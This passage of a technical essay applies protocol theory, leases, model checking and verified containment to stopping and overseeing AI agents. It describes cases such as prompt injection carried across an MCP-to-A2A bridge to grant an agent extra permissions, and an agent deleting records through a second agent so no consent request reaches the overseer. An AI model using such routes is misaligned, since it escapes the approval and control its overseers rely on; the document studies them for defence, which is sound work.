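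Stopping an agent does not require most of this certainty. The enforcement point can apply a stop order as soon as it arrives, without waiting for confirmation. The overseer should assume that the agent is still running until an acknowledgement arrives, and the enforcement point should send one only after the agent has stopped.

The theorem does cause trouble when the overseer wants to replace the agent that is moving customer records and have exactly one agent in charge at every moment. The old agent must then stop if and only if the new one starts, which is the generals' problem again. The overseer can avoid this by accepting a gap with no agent in charge, and starting the new agent only after the old one has acknowledged the stop. Lost messages then make the gap longer but never put two agents in charge.

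### Endpoints that crash and lose their memory

Börger's proof assumes that both programs retain their round numbers. Suppose the sender delivers order A with bit 1, then crashes and restarts in its initial state. It sends the next order, B, also with bit 1. The receiver is waiting for bit 0, so it discards B as a repeat, and later repeats its acknowledgement with bit 1. The sender treats this as the acknowledgement of B, so B is never delivered, even though the line lost no messages.

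Lynch, Mansour and Fekete (1988) proved in *The Data Link Layer* that no repair can work if a crash erases all the memory of the program it hits. This rules out an obvious repair, in which the sender transmits "hello" after a restart and waits for "ready" before it sends an order. John Spinelli independently found a very similar result, and the four published the theorem together in 1993.

The example below follows a construction in *The Fault Span of Crash Failures* (Varghese and Jayaram, 2000). The line loses only two packets and delivers the rest in order.

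| Step | Event | Left on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sender starts with order A and sends "hello". The receiver answers "ready". | "ready", on its way to the sender |
| 2 | The sender crashes and restarts with order B. It sends "hello", reads the old "ready" and sends B. | "hello" and B, on their way to the receiver |
| 3 | The receiver crashes and restarts. It answers "ready", stores B and acknowledges it. | "ready" and an acknowledgement, on their way to the sender |
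| 4 | The sender crashes and restarts with order C. It sends "hello", reads the old "ready", sends C and reads the old acknowledgement. The line loses the new "hello" and C. | nothing |

The sender now has an acknowledgement for C, although C never reached the receiver. A longer handshake only increases the number of crashes needed to cause this failure, because each crash lets one side replay a little more of a normal exchange, until the channel holds a full set of old replies.

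No later step can correct this, because both programs are in the same states as after a successful delivery. Any rules that made the receiver accept one more order from here would also make it accept one more after a real success, when nothing was left to deliver.

The theorem is a strong result because it rules out even a weak guarantee. Lynch and colleagues allow orders to be lost in a crash, and require only that the receiver accepts no order that was never sent, accepts none twice, and eventually gets any order sent after the last crash if the line stays up. However, they assume that the programs ignore the content of the orders, as ordinary transfer protocols do, and that an old packet can stay on the line for any length of time.

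Varghese and Jayaram extended the result to other protocols. If the line can lose packets, crashes can drive any protocol without lasting memory into any combination of states that its programs could reach separately, with any mixture of old packets on the line. So no such protocol can safely pass around a token, which is a right that only one holder may have at a time, such as exclusive permission to change a database. Even on a line that never loses or reorders anything, crashes can put the programs themselves into any such combination.

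A small amount of memory that survives crashes is enough to restore reliable delivery. Lynch and colleagues report that a protocol by Baratz and Segall works if a single bit survives. A stored count of restarts takes more space but is easier to understand. If every greeting and reply carried this count, the sender in step 4, on its third start, would ignore a "ready" left over from its second.

Varghese and Jayaram describe two remedies that need no lasting memory. A restarted program can wait until all old packets must have disappeared, as the routing protocol of the ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet) did. It can also label its packets with a random number that is unlikely to match an old one. Generating such a number is difficult because one computed from the machine's address is the same after every restart, and a clock helps only if it keeps running through the crash.

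Lasting memory was expensive for the early network devices that Varghese and Jayaram discuss, many of which had no disk, but it should add little expense to an agent's enforcement point. The greater danger is that someone restarts the software from a fresh copy, which erases its local files, including any record of a stop. A sensible enforcement point would therefore start up with the agent stopped and wait for permission to let it run. A language model can also lose an instruction from its working memory without a software crash, but the enforcement point would still have the record.

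Lynch and colleagues' second theorem shows that no protocol that reuses a fixed set of packet numbers is correct on a line that can deliver packets in any order, because an old packet can always arrive when its number is being reused. Börger's sliding-window model avoids the problem with numbers that grow without limit. In practice, the theorem isn't a problem for control channels, because 64-bit numbers would last more than 500,000 years at a million messages per second.

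### Perfect queues and undecidable questions

Engineers would also like a program that takes the description of any protocol and reports whether the protocol can ever reach a bad state. Whether such a program can exist depends on the kind of line that carries the messages.

In 1983, Daniel Brand and Pitro Zafiropulo studied finite-state machines that communicate through queues that have no length limit and deliver every message intact and in order. *Verifying Programs with Unreliable Channels* (Abdulla and Jonsson, 1996) explains that such a queue can do the job of the tape in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. *Unreliability in Practical Subclasses of Communicating Systems* (Suresh and Yoshida, 2025) notes that two machines with one queue in each direction are enough for this.

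One way to do this is to store the tape as a sequence of messages, with a marker at the current position. The first machine reads the messages and passes them on, changing only what its program requires near the marker. The second machine sends them back. Each full circuit of the messages carries out one step of the computation.

A checker for all such systems could therefore determine whether any given computer program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so whether the machines can reach a bad state is undecidable, meaning that no procedure always finishes with the right answer. This result depends on the queues being unlimited. If each queue holds at most ten messages, the system has finitely many states, and a computer can in principle check them all.

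### Why lost messages make safety easier to check

Abdulla and Jonsson proved that if the unlimited queues can lose any message at any time, a procedure can decide whether the system ever reaches a bad state. Such queues are easier to analyse than reliable ones partly because a queue that may lose symbols at any moment works poorly as a tape for computation.

The procedure relies on the channel's ability to lose messages. A system whose queue holds the bits 0, 1, 1 can lose a 1 and continue as if the queue had held 0, 1. So if the system can reach a bad state from some queue, it can also reach that state from any longer queue that contains the same messages in the same order.

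The procedure works backwards from the bad states and records the situations that could lead to them. It needs to keep only those with the shortest queues, since these represent all the longer ones. Graham Higman proved that in any infinite list of words over a finite alphabet, some word can be turned into an earlier one by deleting letters. The search therefore cannot keep finding new shortest queues forever, so it must end.

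Abdulla and Jonsson applied the procedure to the alternating-bit protocol to check that sending and delivering items always alternate. From the starting state, this alternation could fail only if a queue already contained a message with bit 0. Both queues start empty, so the protocol is safe for queues of any length and any pattern of losses. The states that cannot lead to a violation form an invariant. In one of them, the queue to the receiver holds copies with bit 1 followed by copies with bit 0, which correspond to the old copies followed by new ones in the written proof.

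They also ran the procedure on sliding-window protocols with up to eight sequence numbers, using a workstation of the 1990s.

| Sequence numbers | Control states | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 640 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 3,024 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 9,216 | 64 |

A control state here combines the states of the sender, the receiver and the specification, but not the contents of the queues. The same formula gives about 34 million control states for a protocol of this design with Kermit's 64 sequence numbers.

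In the worst case, the problem requires far more computation than any computer could perform. Exponential functions such as $2^n$ grow quickly, and towers of exponents grow faster still. Repeating each operation to define the next gives an endless series of ever faster-growing functions. The Ackermann function eventually outgrows all of them, and *Complexity Hierarchies Beyond Elementary* (Schmitz, 2013) places the problem for lossy queues in a still higher class, $\mathbf{F}_{\omega^\omega}$. The proofs of such bounds use systems built to be hard, so the small protocols in the table are probably a better guide to a control channel.

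A designer can also choose a protocol that is easier to check. Suresh and Yoshida study two restricted classes. In the first, every run can be rearranged so that each message arrives immediately after it is sent. In the second, roughly, the programs behave the same way when the queues have a certain maximum length. Most standard protocols no longer meet the original definitions once messages can get lost or programs can crash, so Suresh and Yoshida relaxed the definitions. A computer can still decide whether a protocol belongs to the relaxed classes when the line loses, alters or reorders messages, and the known complexity bounds stay the same.

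In one example that resembles a control channel, a sender transmits "start", some data and "end", and the receiver acknowledges the end. If interference turns a data message into "end", the receiver sends its acknowledgment while the sender is still transmitting. Interference could also turn a control channel's "stop" message into "continue", or the reverse, so a designer needs either a strong check value or a protocol that tolerates such errors.

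### Liveness on a lossy line

Abdulla and Jonsson's methods can also decide whether every run eventually reaches a given set of states, but the answer is often useless. Their model allows the channel to lose every message, so even a well-designed protocol that resends its messages fails the test.

The usual remedy is to assume that the line is fair, meaning that if the sender keeps transmitting forever, infinitely many messages arrive. Börger's liveness proof relies on such an assumption. Adding fairness, however, makes it undecidable whether every stop order eventually takes effect on a lossy line, so no checker can answer this for every protocol. Baier, Bertrand and Schnoebelen, in *Verifying nondeterministic probabilistic channel systems against ω-regular linear-time properties*, list further undecidable questions for lossy queues, including whether a system can return to certain states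 infinitely often and whether its queues stay below some fixed length.

A person can still prove liveness for an individual protocol, as Börger did.

Baier and colleagues recover some automatic checking by treating message loss as random. Each message in a queue has a fixed chance of being lost at every step, while a scheduler makes the choices that the model leaves open, such as which program moves next. An algorithm can then decide whether some scheduler makes the system visit certain states infinitely often with probability 1. No algorithm can decide whether some scheduler does so with probability above zero, because a scheduler may use the entire history of the run in ways that no program could compute. This question becomes decidable too if schedulers have only finite memory.

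### Assumptions that a designer can change

An impossibility theorem covers every protocol that satisfies its assumptions, including those not yet invented, so engineers need not look for a cleverer exchange of messages. It does not give the frequency of failures, which may be low enough to ignore, and it does not apply to a design that violates one of its assumptions.

| What no design can provide | Assumption behind the theorem | Ways to escape it |
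|---|---|---|
| Two endpoints that always act together or not at all | The line may lose any message | Let one endpoint act first, or accept a small chance of a mismatch |
| Reliable delivery after crashes | A crash erases all memory, and old packets can arrive at any time | Keep a little lasting memory, limit how long packets survive, or use random restart numbers |
| Reliable delivery with reused packet numbers | The line can reorder packets without limit | Limit how long packets survive, or use numbers too large to run out |
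| A safety checker for every protocol | Queues are perfect and unlimited | Limit the queues, or model them as lossy |
| A liveness checker for every protocol | Queues are lossy but fair | Restrict the protocol, or prove its liveness by hand |

None of these changes can deliver a stop order over a line that has gone dead. To stop the AI in that case, the designer has to make it treat silence as an order to stop.

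### Permission that expires

The standard solution is a lease, a permission that expires unless the overseer renews it. The enforcement point lets the agent start an action only while the lease is valid. The overseer can stop the agent by not renewing the lease, and a broken line has the same effect.

Suppose a lease lasts 30 seconds after a renewal arrives, and the overseer's software sends a renewal every 9 seconds. Messages take up to 2 seconds to arrive, the agent's clock runs 1% slow, and the longest uninterruptible action takes 5 seconds. The table gives the longest time the agent can continue after the overseer sends the last renewal.

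| Stage | Longest duration |
|---|---|
| The last renewal travels to the enforcement point | 2 seconds |
| The lease runs out on the slow clock | 30.3 seconds |
| The action under way finishes | 5 seconds |
| Total | 37.3 seconds |

An explicit stop order is still worth sending because it takes effect within 7 seconds if it arrives. The lease covers cases where the order doesn't arrive.

The lease turns the liveness property "every stop eventually takes effect" into a safety property with a deadline. After 37.3 seconds without sending a renewal, the overseer knows that the agent has stopped, even if no acknowledgement ever arrives. The overseer does not need common knowledge for this. The enforcement point still cannot tell whether the overseer ended the lease or the line lost the renewals, so the stop is not common knowledge and the theorem by Halpern and Moses still holds.

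The drawback is that the agent sometimes stops when nobody wanted it to. After a successful renewal, the line can lose the next two without harm, because the third leaves after 27 seconds and arrives by the 29th second. If the line loses that one too, the lease expires before the next arrives. With an independent loss rate of 5%, the chance of three losses in a row is $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. The overseer's software sends 9,600 renewals a day, so the agent would stop by mistake about once a day.

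Sending renewals every 5 seconds makes accidental stops much rarer without delaying a real stop. At least five renewals in a row must then be lost before the lease ends, which would happen at most about twice a year. But real losses tend to come in bursts, and a 40-second outage stops the agent however often the overseer sends renewals.

The calculation also depends on the 2-second limit on message delay. A renewal that sat in a queue for ten minutes could revive an expired lease. To prevent this, the enforcement point can request each renewal and count the 30 seconds from when it sends the request. The overseer always replies after the request, so the agent stops within 35.3 seconds of the last reply, however long that reply takes to arrive. Each request needs a number that the enforcement point has never used before, or an old reply could match a new request. Avoiding reuse after a crash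 again requires lasting memory or a random number.

The clock can be as unreliable as the line. If an operator suspends the computer that runs the enforcement point, its clock may stop, and when the computer resumes an hour later, the lease can still appear to have 20 seconds left. The 5-second limit on actions can also fail, for instance if the agent has started a long job on another server that continues without the agent.

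A lease is suitable only where stopping is safe. If the enforcement point has to finish or undo a half-completed move of customer records when the lease runs out, the 5 seconds must include the time this takes.

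## Exhaustive computer checks of protocol models, from file transfer to AI agents

The written proof of the alternating-bit protocol depended on a person finding the right invariant. A model checker is a program that visits every reachable state of a finite-state model, so its user doesn't need to find an invariant. The user supplies the starting state, the permitted steps and the property to check. Researchers used model checkers on relatives of Kermit in the 1990s, and in 2026 researchers used them on the protocols that connect AI agents.

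### The states of the alternating-bit protocol

A model checker keeps a list of the states it has found, beginning with the starting state. It takes each state in order, works out every step permitted there, and adds any new states to the end of the list. When it reaches the end of the list, it has visited every reachable state. If it finds a state that violates the property being checked, it prints the steps that led there. This sequence is a counterexample, and no shorter one exists because the checker works through the list in order.

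A small model of the alternating-bit protocol has four parts: the bit of the sender's current item, the bit the receiver expects, the line to the receiver and the line back. Each line is empty or carries one message with bit 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. The sender can put its current bit on the line to the receiver whenever that line is empty, which covers both sending and resending. The receiver can do the same with its latest acknowledgement on the line back. Either line can lose its message.

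From the starting state, these steps lead to 24 of the 36 combinations. In six of the other 12, an old item is about to reach a receiver that would store it as new. In the remaining six, an acknowledgement is on its way for an item the receiver does not have. The invariant in the written proof excludes the same 12 combinations.

Suppose a programmer forgets the rule about repeats, so that the receiver stores whatever arrives. A checker looking for items stored twice would print four steps:

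1. The sender sends the first item.
2. The receiver stores it.
3. The sender's timer runs out before an acknowledgement arrives, and it sends the item again.
4. The receiver stores the second copy.

The line loses nothing in this run. A tester who only tried the program on a fast connection might never see the fault.

If each line can hold up to $k$ messages, the number of reachable states is $2(k+1)^2(k+2)$.

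| Messages per line | Combinations | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 24 |
| 2 | 196 | 72 |
| 3 | 900 | 160 |
| 10 | 16,760,836 | 2,904 |

The reachable states grow slowly here because old messages always come before new ones on the line, which rules out most combinations.

Dini and colleagues modeled the same protocol both as an abstract state machine, the notation Huggins used, and in TLA+, a specification language designed by Lamport. They describe the two models as equivalent in meaning. Both of the 2026 studies of AI agents below used TLC, a model checker for TLA+.

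### Where checking becomes impractical

The size of a model depends heavily on what the designer adds to it. Lengthening the file increases the number of states only roughly in proportion. *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (2018) gives figures for the bounded retransmission protocol, a file transfer with a limited number of retries. With four retries, the model has 4,139 states for a file of 64 chunks and 32,811, about eight times as many, for a file of 512 chunks.

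Adding participants makes a check far larger. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, modelled AI agents that work on shared computer code. Before changing a part of the code, an agent must take a lock, which only one agent can hold at a time. Three agents gave 525 states, five gave about 33,000, and seven gave 2.1 million, so each extra agent multiplied the count by about eight. TLC took 57 seconds to check the seven-agent version. If the time also grew eightfold with each extra agent, ten agents would take about eight hours and twelve about three weeks, unless memory ran out first.

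Messages between agents can make exhaustive checking impractical sooner. Xia and colleagues gave TLC 300 seconds to check each of their five hard models with the most channels, and it finished four. It ran out of time on the fifth, a manufacturing task with seven agents and 16 channels, even though each channel could hold at most three messages.

The type of question also matters. In the 2018 paper, the widely used tool PRISM ran out of memory on a model with only 16,427 states when used to compute the probability of a certain failure across many values of the lines' reliability. Newer methods avoid storing every state separately. *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020) reports analysing versions of the same protocol with several million states in under 100 MB of memory.

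### A file transfer that reports "don't know"

D'Argenio, Katoen and colleagues checked the Bounded Retransmission Protocol because Philips used it in a product (*The Bounded Retransmission Protocol must be on time!*, 1997). It works like the alternating-bit protocol, except that the sender gives up on the whole file after a fixed number of retries on one chunk. The sender then reports the outcome to its client, the program that requested the transfer.

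| Report to the sender's client | When the sender gives it | What the client can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| OK | The last chunk's acknowledgement arrived | The receiver has the whole file |
| Not OK | Retries ran out on an earlier chunk | The receiver does not have the whole file |
| Don't know | Retries ran out on the last chunk | The receiver may lack the last chunk |

The third report is necessary because, as in the two generals problem, a missing acknowledgement for the last chunk could mean that the line lost either the chunk or the acknowledgement.

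A textbook chapter, *Bounded Re-transmission Protocol*, describes a version in which each side ends in either success or failure. Without the third option, the sender may wrongly record a failure when the receiver has the complete file. The receiver's conclusion is always right in this version, and the sender never records a success that the receiver does not share.

### The timing conditions

In Börger's model, resending an item too early only wastes time, because every acknowledgement carries a bit. Acknowledgements in the Philips protocol carry no bit, so resending too early can lose data. If the sender's timer runs out while the acknowledgement of chunk 1 is still on its way, the sender resends the chunk, the receiver acknowledges both copies, and the sender treats the second acknowledgement as the one for chunk 2. If the line has lost chunk 2, the sender still goes on to chunk 3. Chunk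 3 has the same bit as chunk 1, so the receiver discards it as a repeat but acknowledges it. The receiver then stores chunk 4 directly after chunk 1.

The sender's timer must therefore run longer than any round trip. If a message takes at most $T_D$ to arrive, the timer's duration $T_1$ must satisfy $T_1 > 2T_D$, plus any time the receiver needs for processing. D'Argenio and colleagues used Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, to show that under this condition a chunk and an acknowledgement are never in transit at the same time.

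The receiver also needs a timer, because a sender that gives up on a dead line cannot notify the receiver. The original description required this timer to exceed the number of retries times $T_1$. D'Argenio and colleagues note that this minimum is too short. The run below shows why, using messages that take up to 2 seconds, a 5-second sender timer and four retries.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Chunk 7 arrives and the receiver starts its timer, but the line loses the acknowledgement |
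| 5 to 15 s | Three retries fail |
| 20 s | The sender makes its last retry, which arrives at 22 s |
| 24 s | The acknowledgement arrives, and the sender sends chunk 8 |
| 24 to 39 s | The line loses four copies of chunk 8 |
| 44 s | The sender makes its last retry |
| 46 s | Chunk 8 arrives |

The original rule requires only that the receiver wait more than 20 seconds. A receiver that waited 21 seconds would report a failure while the sender was still on course to deliver the file. In general, with $m$ retries, the gap between two new chunks can reach $2mT_1 + 3T_D$. The textbook chapter's minimum, $m + 1$ times the longest round trip, is also 20 seconds here, so it has the same problem.

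After abandoning a file, the sender must also wait before it starts another. Until the receiver's timer runs out, the receiver is still waiting for the next chunk of the old file, and it could discard the first chunk of the new one as a repeat. Earlier descriptions assumed that the sender waited until the receiver had detected the failure. D'Argenio and colleagues called this assumption unrealistic, because a distant sender cannot detect when that happens, and added a fixed delay to the protocol. A delay as long as the receiver's timer is enough, because no chunk is still in transit when the sender gives up.

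Other checks of the protocol also rely on timing assumptions, including those by Giannakopoulou, in *Modelling and Analysis of the Bounded-Retransmission Protocol*, and in IRIF's *TReX Examples*.

### An overseer's display of "stopped"

A stop order is like a file with a single chunk. For such a file, the specification by D'Argenio and colleagues allows only two reports, "OK" and "don't know", because the only chunk is also the last one. An overseer's display should therefore change to "stopped" when the enforcement point acknowledges that the agent has stopped, and to "unknown" if the retries run out, because the agent could then be either running or stopped. If the agent works under a lease, the display can change from "unknown" to "stopped" once the 37.3 seconds calculated earlier have passed since the last renewal.

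The timing conditions matter here too. If acknowledgements do not identify the order they answer, a late acknowledgement of "pause" could make the display show "stopped". Numbering them prevents this, as it does in Kermit, so that the sender's timer affects only speed. The lease's duration still depends on the true limits on delay, and the 20-second rule above shows the risk of working out such limits by intuition.

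### From written specifications to checked models

Protocols for AI agents are mostly written in ordinary English. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) turned five of them into TLA+ models. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools such as databases, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand tasks to another. The other three cover negotiation between agents, communication between agents, and the connection between code editors and coding agents.

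Zheng and Zhang first collected each protocol's official documents and ranked them, so that the main text overrode diagrams and example programs. They extracted every clause that affects behaviour or security, which gave 37 clauses from eight documents for MCP. For each clause, they recorded who must act and whether the wording was "must", "should" or "may". They then converted the clauses into a structured intermediate form and compiled that into TLA+. People still had to interpret the English, which can introduce errors.

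Each action in the models is one of three kinds. Protocol actions are steps that the specification permits, such as a tool call. Environment actions are non-malicious events, such as a password expiring or a connection failing. Adversary actions are an attacker's moves, such as prompt injection, which places instructions in text that the AI model will read. Every step of a counterexample has one of these labels, so a reader can tell whether the failure needs an attacker or can happen in normal use.

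TLC checked each model against 11 principles, written as invariants.

| Principle | Condition |
|---|---|
| Identity | No action succeeds for a participant without a verified identity |
| Capability attestation | Each list of tools or abilities is cryptographically tied to the agent that declared it |
| Delegation | An agent cannot pass on permissions it did not have |
| Prompt integrity | Outside text cannot change the controlling instructions |
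| Consent | Sensitive operations need the user's explicit consent first |
| Audit | Every operation leaves a record |
| Secure failure | Errors lead to the most restrictive behaviour |
| Credentials | Closing a session revokes its credentials |
| Message format | Every message has a defined structure and a valid type |
| Session lifecycle | The rules cover every state of a session, including suspension and recovery from errors |
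| Composition | Security properties survive when protocols are combined |

Some of these conditions are weaker in the formal version than they sound. The audit invariant requires only that there be at least as many records as messages, so a log that recorded one message twice and missed another would satisfy it.

Zheng and Zhang found 33 violations among the 55 pairs of a protocol and a principle. They chose the principles themselves, so not all of the violations break the protocols' own rules. They distinguish four kinds: violations of a "must" clause, of a "should" clause, of a principle the specification never mentions, and of a principle that concerns a layer the protocol lacks entirely. A2A, for instance, has no rules on consent, so its violation of the consent principle is a gap in the design.

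They then turned counterexamples into tests of real software. An adapter translates each action in the model into a call to the program, and the test checks whether the program violates the same condition. They ran 42 tests on official software kits and reference servers, and report that the tests confirmed violations. In one case, the reference software kit for MCP did not clean the output of tools, although the MCP specification requires servers to do so.

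The March 2026 version does not include a count of how many of the 42 tests confirmed a violation, and it leaves out many details while developers respond. The evidence from real software is therefore harder to judge than the method.

### False and ambiguous findings

A counterexample shows only that the model can fail. Zheng and Zhang therefore sort the results into six categories.

| Category | Meaning |
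|---|---|
| Specification failure | The written rules allow the violation |
| Implementation failure | The rules forbid it, but the software allows it |
| Both | The rules are weak and the software is unsafe |
| Model failure | The modeller added an unsupported assumption, so the finding is false |
| Ambiguity failure | The documents do not settle what should happen |
| Pass | The property holds for both the rules and the software |

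The negotiation protocol, which exists only as a white paper, has the largest share of ambiguity failures. Two programmers may read an ambiguous sentence differently and write programs that do not work together.

### Failures that appear when protocols are combined

Companies often run several of these protocols together, with a program called a bridge passing material between them. Zheng and Zhang built five models of such combinations and checked 21 invariants in total. TLC found violations of 20 invariants, and checking each protocol separately could not have found any of these violations.

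Combining protocols can break an invariant that holds for one of them. A check of A2A alone shows that every A2A action preserves the invariant, but it doesn't cover the new actions that the bridge adds. In one of the models, an attacker places instructions in a tool's output, the bridge carries them from MCP into A2A, and an agent there receives permissions beyond its original grant.

A consent requirement can fail without an attacker. Suppose the agent moving customer records needs approval to delete the old ones through its database tool. If it can ask a second agent to delete them through a protocol with no consent rules, the records can be deleted without the overseer receiving a request. A control channel's enforcement point therefore has to cover every path to the records.

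The figure of 20 out of 21 is weak evidence of how often real combinations fail. None of the protocols has security rules for bridges, so the modelled bridges had few restrictions, which made failures likely. A designer can still use the models to find out which restrictions a bridge needs.

### Repairing protocols with counterexamples

Xia and colleagues used model checking to design protocols as well as test them. Their system, TraceFix, starts from a plain description of a job for several AI agents. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, lists the agents, the locks and the channels between them, then writes a step-by-step program for each agent in a language that translates to TLA+. TLC checks the result. If TLC finds a counterexample, the language model uses it to revise the programs.

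TLC checked that no two agents hold the same lock at once, that the agents never deadlock, and that they leave no lock held and no message unread at the end. On 48 tasks, 30 protocols (62.5%) passed on the first attempt, and the others needed at most four repairs each. Fourteen of the 16 easy tasks passed on the first attempt, but only four of the 16 hard ones did. Every task that involved only locks passed on the first attempt, so the failures came from messages.

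Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repairs. One involved seven agents writing a survey paper. A data analyst handled one request from each researcher and then finished. A reviewer sent one researcher's section back for revision, and that researcher asked the analyst for new figures. The analyst had already finished, so the researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. TLC's counterexample was 97 steps long. After two repairs, TLC found no violation in 7.7 million states.

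An approval channel could fail in the same way. If an overseer's software closes after answering the expected number of requests, an agent that retries a failed step will wait forever for another approval.

### What happened when the agents ran

The checked programs become written instructions for the AI agents, which may not follow them. TraceFix therefore adds a monitor that rejects any message or lock request outside the declared list. Xia and colleagues compared this setup with three others in simulated tasks, running each setup 432 times with a small model, gpt-5-mini.

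| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Checked protocol with a monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Software handles all coordination | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Written instructions without the monitor's protocol checks | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Free conversation in a chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The monitor checks whether a message is on the list, but not whether the agent sends it at the right point. According to Xia and colleagues, this is why 8.8% of the monitored runs still got stuck. A monitor that also tracked each agent's place in the program could presumably prevent many of these cases.

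Full control by software produced the fewest stuck runs, but it left many tasks unfinished because it could not adapt when a tool failed. That is a drawback for ordinary work, but it seems more acceptable for a stop order, where the agent should not improvise.

These comparisons mix the effects of the protocol and the software around it. In a separate test, Xia and colleagues used the monitor in every run and varied only the protocol. On 15 tasks, protocols that had failed TLC's check got stuck in 31.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for those that had passed. The gap was widest when the researchers made tools fail on purpose, as one would expect if the check removes faults that appear only in unusual sequences.

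Five of the 29 repairs followed a timeout, where the model was too large for TLC to finish checking. These repairs usually allowed fewer messages in a channel or simplified the rules for retries. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can remove behaviour that the task needed. These repairs therefore deserve suspicion, because the repaired protocol can pass the check by doing an easier job than the original task.

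### Cancellation in a model of an agent's tasks

TraceFix does not check liveness, because a reviewer may legitimately reject work any number of times. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, October 2025) does include liveness. Its model follows each part of an agent's work through 11 states, from "created" through "ready", "dispatching" and "in progress" to "completed", "error" or "canceled". The paper lists 14 properties for this lifecycle and another 16 for the main agent that divides up the work.

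Two of the lifecycle properties resemble what an overseer would want. The first, a safety property, is that a canceled sub-task stays canceled. The second, a liveness property, is that every sub-task eventually reaches "completed", "error" or "canceled".

Allegrini and colleagues report no run of a model checker, and some of their properties don't allow for cancellation. One requires every sub-task in "dispatching" to reach "in progress" eventually, but a sub-task canceled while dispatching must stay canceled, which violates the property. Another requires a sub-task that is waiting for a permitted retry to go to "dispatching" in the very next step, so it can't be canceled first. Read literally, the two properties together require a sub-task with a scheduled retry to start again before anyone can cancel it. Adding "or canceled" to each property would fix the problem, which a model checker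 would probably have exposed immediately.

The "canceled" state is also part of the main agent's records. If an outside agent does the work, the model has no separate state for whether that agent has stopped.

### A project that checks its own models

Some developers of agent software have built such models. OpenClaw is a project for running personal AI agents, and its official page *Formal verification (security models)* lists TLA+ models of its riskiest functions. One model covers commands that the agent runs on a connected computer. Each command must be on a list of allowed commands and, if the user has set it up, must receive live approval. In the model, each approval carries a token so that nobody can use it twice, which is the property the overseer wanted for deletions.

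Many of the models are paired with a deliberately broken version that TLC should reject. In one pair, which concerns a limit on pending requests, the broken version checks the limit and records the request in two separate steps, so two simultaneous requests can both pass the check and exceed the limit. The broken versions help show that a check can detect errors, since a check that could never fail would also pass the correct model.

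According to the page, the models do not prove that OpenClaw is secure in all respects or cover the full program, and the program may change while the models stay the same. The results also depend on correct configuration and hold only within the bounds TLC explored. Outsiders cannot currently repeat the checks because the models are no longer publicly accessible.

### Small bounds and messages reduced to labels

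Even in a small model, a counterexample is valid if the model is faithful. Finding no counterexample is weaker evidence. Zheng and Zhang used two or three agents and two capabilities, and they note that larger cases could still fail.

Bounding a model can hide a fault in the protocol. With Kermit's 64 packet numbers, a window of 33 is too large, but the receiver can confuse an old packet with a new one only after it has stored 32 packets, so a model with a 20-packet file would pass every check. A model with four packet numbers and a window of three would reveal the same fault within a few steps, so a designer does better to scale down all the numbers together than to shorten only the file. Xia and colleagues tested their bound by raising the limit on each channel from three messages to five and seven, and found no new violations in the four models whose checks finished.

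Models also leave out what messages mean. D'Argenio and colleagues removed the file's contents from their Uppaal model because including them would have produced far too many states. This was safe because, under the protocol's rules, the contents never affect what the programs do next.

An AI agent does examine them. In a TraceFix model, a reviewer's message carries a label such as "accept" or "revise", and TLC checks both possibilities under every order of events. It can establish that neither answer leads to a deadlock, but not whether the work deserved acceptance. Zheng and Zhang model prompt injection as a step an attacker may take. The checker then shows what could follow from a successful injection, without estimating how often a real model would obey one.

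A designer can avoid this loss of meaning for the simplest orders. If the enforcement point accepts a fixed list of orders, such as "stop" and "pause", and applies them without involving the AI model, the label is the whole message, so checking the labels covers everything the orders do. This does not work for an order such as "be more careful with the old records", because only the AI model can carry it out.

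## Machine-checked proofs about the software around an AI model

Börger's safety proof for the alternating-bit protocol holds for every pattern of lost messages, including the one a saboteur would choose. A similar proof about an AI agent would have to hold for everything the AI model might do. Nobody can predict what a large language model might do, but its output has no effect until ordinary software acts on it, and people can prove properties of ordinary software.

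Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a safety theorem of this kind in *Containment Verification* and check it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny proofs can use induction, so they do not need the small bounds that a TLC check does.

### Allowing for every action

The theorem concerns software in which the AI model can affect the world only through a typed action interface, a fixed list of well-formed actions such as "read this file" or "call this tool". In the Dafny program, the model is a procedure with no code that returns one of these actions. Dafny has no information about which action it returns, so it accepts a proof only if the proof works for all of them.

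This is the unconstrained-model assumption, known in the literature as havoc semantics. It covers models that make mistakes as well as models that use information about the software to try to get around it. Moon and Varshney compare the idea to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop into place by gravity when active control is lost.

Kermit uses its check value to reject packets that the proof does not allow for. An agent's software similarly has a parser, which turns the model's text into an action from the list. The proof covers only what happens after the parser supplies a well-formed action.

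An unconstrained model may also never do anything useful, so no proof of this kind can show that the agent finishes its work. Huggins's liveness result needed a condition on the network for a similar reason.

### The theorem and its proof

Moon and Varshney describe the software as a system that moves from state to state. In state $s$ it receives an action $a$ from the AI model, produces a boundary event $e$ and enters state $s'$. A boundary event is something the software does to the outside world, such as reading a file. If the software rejects the action, the event is "no effect". A policy $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ is a condition that each step either satisfies or violates, for instance that the software reads files only from a permitted folder.

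The proof uses two descriptions of the software, a simple model $M$ and a detailed model $I$, each with its own version of the policy. It assumes that every step of $M$ satisfies its policy $\Pi_M$ under every possible sequence of actions, and that $I$ refines $M$. Refinement means that some relation $\mathcal{R}$ pairs states of $M$ with states of $I$, some relation $\mathcal{Q}$ pairs their events, and the following conditions hold.

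- Matching start: the two starting states are a pair, $(s_M^0, s_I^0) \in \mathcal{R}$.
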